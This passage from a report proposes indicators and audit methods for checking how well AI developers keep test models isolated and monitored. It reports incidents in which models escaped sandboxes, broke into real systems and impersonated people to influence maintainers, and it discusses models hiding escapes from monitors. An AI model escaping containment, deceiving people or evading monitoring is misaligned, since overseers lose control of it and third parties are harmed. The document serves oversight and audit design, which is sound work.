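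The best defence against Goodhart's law is to measure directly how well a safeguard works, at times and places the company doesn't choose. For example, an auditor could secretly insert 50 realistic fake alerts among the real ones and count how many staff deal with properly. Because staff don't know which alerts are fake, the easiest way for the company to do well is to deal with all of them properly. If staff deal properly with 40 of the 50, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

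### Seven candidate measures

The table defines seven measures. The time limits are illustrative, and a company would have to fix its own in advance.

| Practice | Number counted | Out of | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Test runs for which someone tried to reach the internet from inside the same setup in the previous 24 hours, and failed | All test runs that were supposed to be isolated, including contractors' | The developer, its contractors, auditors with access to logs |
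| Alert to decision | Serious alerts on which a named person recorded a decision and reasons within 24 hours | All serious alerts in the period, including any still open | The developer, auditors with access to logs |
| Evaluations before release | Required evaluations whose final results reached the decision-makers before they approved the model | All evaluations that the company's rules required when testing began | Auditors; outsiders in part, if the company publishes dates |
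| Overdue safety fixes | Fixes past their original due date that nobody has verified as working | All fixes that fell due in the past year, plus older ones still open | The developer, auditors |
| Monitored activity | Hours of AI agents' work that a person or automated monitor checked within 24 hours | All hours of agents' work inside the company, including tests and training | The developer, auditors with records of computing use |
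| Dated commitments | Public safety commitments that the company met on time and in their original wording | All commitments that fell due in the year, including withdrawn ones | Anyone |
| Staff objections | Written safety objections that received a written reply, stating what someone had checked, before the disputed action went ahead | All written safety objections | The staff involved, the developer, auditors |

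Isolation and monitoring are the strongest candidates for measurement, because weaknesses in these controls contributed directly to the 2026 incidents. But this evidence is retrospective, so only later failures can test whether the measures predict incidents.

A simple isolation check would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke through limits that were in place, because such a check doesn't detect weaknesses in those limits. The definition of an isolation failure also has to exclude other misbehaviour. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real software maintainers, although no model had escaped its sandbox. The model acted outside its task, but its isolation did not fail. A company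 could raise its score by testing only whether a single blocked website is reachable, or by deciding after an escape that the test had never needed isolation. It therefore has to record whether a test needs isolation before running it. OpenAI has described the tests that the contractor Irregular ran on its models as "intended to be isolated from the internet", so those runs would count toward the total.

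How quickly staff respond to an alert is a poor measure of how well they handle it. If speed were the measure, OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert would count as a success as long as the on-call staff recorded their reasons that day. An auditor should therefore give a second reviewer a random sample of decisions, without revealing what happened next, and report how often the reviewer disagrees with the original decision. The volume of alerts is also a problem. Mills reported tens of thousands of episodes under investigation, and a company under pressure to answer every alert within a day could make its monitor less sensitive.

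One measure is the share of required evaluations a company finishes before release, since later results can't inform the release decision. But there is no direct evidence that companies with more complete testing have fewer failures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, was released after it did well on the company's tests. OpenAI's staff have used models widely before outside testers had finished, so the measure should treat the start of broad internal use as a release. A company could also shorten its list of required evaluations, so the measure counts the evaluations required when testing began.

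Late fixes were a warning at Texas City, but they also occur at sites in reasonable condition. H2tools, a website on hydrogen safety, describes an audit that found a safety management system in fairly good shape, although three corrective actions from the previous audit were unfinished and a hazard analysis was several months overdue. One late fix is weak evidence, and a rising share of late fixes is more informative. Companies can manipulate the figure by setting generous deadlines or by marking unfinished work as closed, as Davis-Besse's owner did. Counting fixes as complete only once they are verified makes this harder.

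The share of agents' work that a company reports as monitored depends as much on which work it counts in the total as on how much it checks. OpenAI's review of its coding agents, for example, did not cover the security tests that led to the July incident. If coding agents worked 90,000 hours and test agents 10,000 (invented figures), a company that monitored only the coding agents could report 100% of coding-agent hours or 90% of all hours. Neither figure would show that it was ignoring the most dangerous work, so it should report the share separately for agents with powerful permissions. Auditors can compare the stated total with records of computing use. They also need to test the monitor with planted misbehaviour, because one that reads everything and never raises an alarm would still score 100%.

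Of the seven practices, keeping commitments is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it has the least evidence behind it as a warning sign of incidents, because the apparent link between weakened promises to pause and the 2026 incidents is unreliable. A company can also score well by promising little, so one with no commitments due should report "none" rather than 100%.

OpenAI's executives told employees who worried about monitoring that the tests had to move quickly. The definition in the table would not count that as a proper reply, because it did not address who was watching the tests. Companies could game this measure by sending standard letters or discouraging objections. *Culture follows structure*, a report by HSSIB, England's health care safety investigator, describes staff silence as "a rational adaptation to the environment" where the right conditions for speaking up are absent.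 A company that answers all three of its objections may be less safe than one that answers 45 out of 50, so this measure needs to be paired with an anonymous survey asking whether staff would object.

### A worked example

HSE's guide for chemical plants pairs a measure of upkeep with a measure of results, and the same can be done for isolating model runs. The upkeep measure is the share of runs with verified isolation. To measure results, an auditor picks 2,000 runs at random each quarter and checks network equipment records, which the model can't edit, for traffic that got out. The numbers in this example are invented.

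| Quarter | Runs supposed to be isolated | Runs with verified isolation | Sampled runs with traffic getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 14,000 (70%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |
| Second | 20,000 | 19,000 (95%) | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) |
| Third, with a new model | 20,000 | 19,800 (99%) | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) |

Upkeep improved and escapes fell between the first and second quarters, which is encouraging but could be luck. If the true escape rate had stayed the same, the seven escapes would have split between the quarters at least this favourably about 6% of the time.

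The third quarter is harder to explain as luck, since a rise from 1 to at least 12 would happen by chance in only about 1 in 600 cases. The upkeep figure was the best so far, so a manager who saw only that column would have seen an improvement. If 11 of the 12 escapes happened in runs with verified isolation, the check no longer detects the way traffic gets out. The company should suspend similar tests and repair the control, because extending the same check to the remaining 1% of runs would achieve almost nothing. The sample suggests about 120 escapes among all 20,000 runs, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 210.

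Developers can still game a pair of measures if both are calculated from the same total number of runs. Suppose the company had added 80,000 trivial runs in the first quarter on machines with no network hardware. Its verified share would have risen from 70% to 94%, and its escape rate would have fallen from 0.3% to 0.06%, with the same 60 or so escapes as before. Both measures would have improved although nothing had become safer. To prevent this, the company would have to report hacking tests separately from everything else, using categories that someone else defined.

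### Safety performance indicators for self-driving cars

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars, already links measures like these to specific claims about safety. It requires a safety case, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The company must attach safety performance indicators, each a measurement with a threshold, to claims in that argument. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that when a reading crosses the threshold, the company must treat the attached claim as false. A claim can also be false when its indicator has not crossed its threshold.

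An AI developer might claim that models in hacking tests can't reach the internet, and set a threshold of one escape in 10,000 runs. In the worked example, the third quarter's rate of 60 in 10,000 would exceed that threshold, so the company could no longer use the claim to justify testing. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering their speed to taking the whole fleet off the road. The AI equivalents would range from removing some of an agent's permissions to stopping all tests, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, after the damage had occurred.

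UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends that companies compare their leading measures' predictions with later outcomes and adjust the measures accordingly. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators of how well the other indicators work. One records every loss that occurs without a warning from any lower-level measure. If a developer had five escapes and its leading indicators gave a warning before only one, the indicators' sensitivity would be 20%, and Perrow's pessimism would look justified.

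However, the standard gives the company a lot of discretion. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that whoever writes the safety case has latitude to define "safe", so a lenient threshold could make almost any record acceptable. Ratiu and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee in advance that leading indicators will predict well enough, or that a warning will leave time to respond. Their paper analyses the reasoning behind the indicators and does not test whether using them reduces crashes.

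### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. A risk indicator shows how large the danger is. The most important one is the model's capability, and others come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI for hacking. A control indicator shows whether safeguards are strong enough to keep the risk within an agreed limit as capabilities increase. Under the framework, developers set the target for a control by estimating the probability of each step on the path to harm.

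Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model tries to leave its test environment in 2% of runs, isolation stops 99% of attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the escapes. Undetected escapes then occur in 2 of every 100,000 runs. If the next model tries to leave in 6% of runs, isolation must stop about 99.7% of attempts to keep that rate the same. If the new model is also better at hiding, so that monitoring catches only half of its escapes, isolation must stop about 99.93%. Isolation that still stopped only 99% of attempts would therefore miss its target before the new model had caused any harm.

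This calculation most directly addresses the worry that models outgrow their controls. It has the same weakness as the nuclear regulator's method when applied to AI, because many of the probabilities would be guesses and the steps may not be independent. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations have often multiplied small chances of component failure and then ignored the result because it looked tiny. Developers should therefore use the calculation to find out which control needs to improve, and distrust any reassuring total.

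### What each level of audit could check

A company could adopt either of these systems and score itself. In their January 2026 proposal for outside audits, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each requiring deeper access than the last. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
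| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; limited documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews across several teams | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
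| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models; continuous monitoring; safety-related internal messages; any relevant employee | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the first already achievable and expected the second to be ready by mid-2026. The third and fourth were not yet feasible, but they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

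At the first level, auditors could check dated commitments and some release dates, but would have to take most other figures on trust. Most of the seven measures become possible at the second level, where auditors could read test logs, release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns. An audit at this level can measure upkeep quite well, but it can easily miss rare failures. A random sample of 400 runs would estimate the share with verified isolation to within about five percentage points, but it would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Checking how much of its AI activity a company monitors would ideally take the third level, where auditors could watch continuously and account for the company's computing use.

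Deeper access won't help if auditors examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors draw conclusions about a whole company that are true only of the part they examined. For example, they might find that a flagship product is well controlled but never examine an internal model with broader permissions. An audit of public products would have missed the failures of 2026, which happened in tests. An audit of one company's own systems could also have missed some of them because, according to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular ran the test environments involved in the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta and in one of OpenAI's.

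An audit also needs consequences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that work auditors cannot assess be put on hold, under the same restrictions as work that fails, until the audit meeting takes place. After a failure, the restrictions normally remain until someone has verified the remedy, even while the company appeals. These rules remove the advantage of delay. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. They also want the money for third-level audits to come from somewhere other than the audited company.
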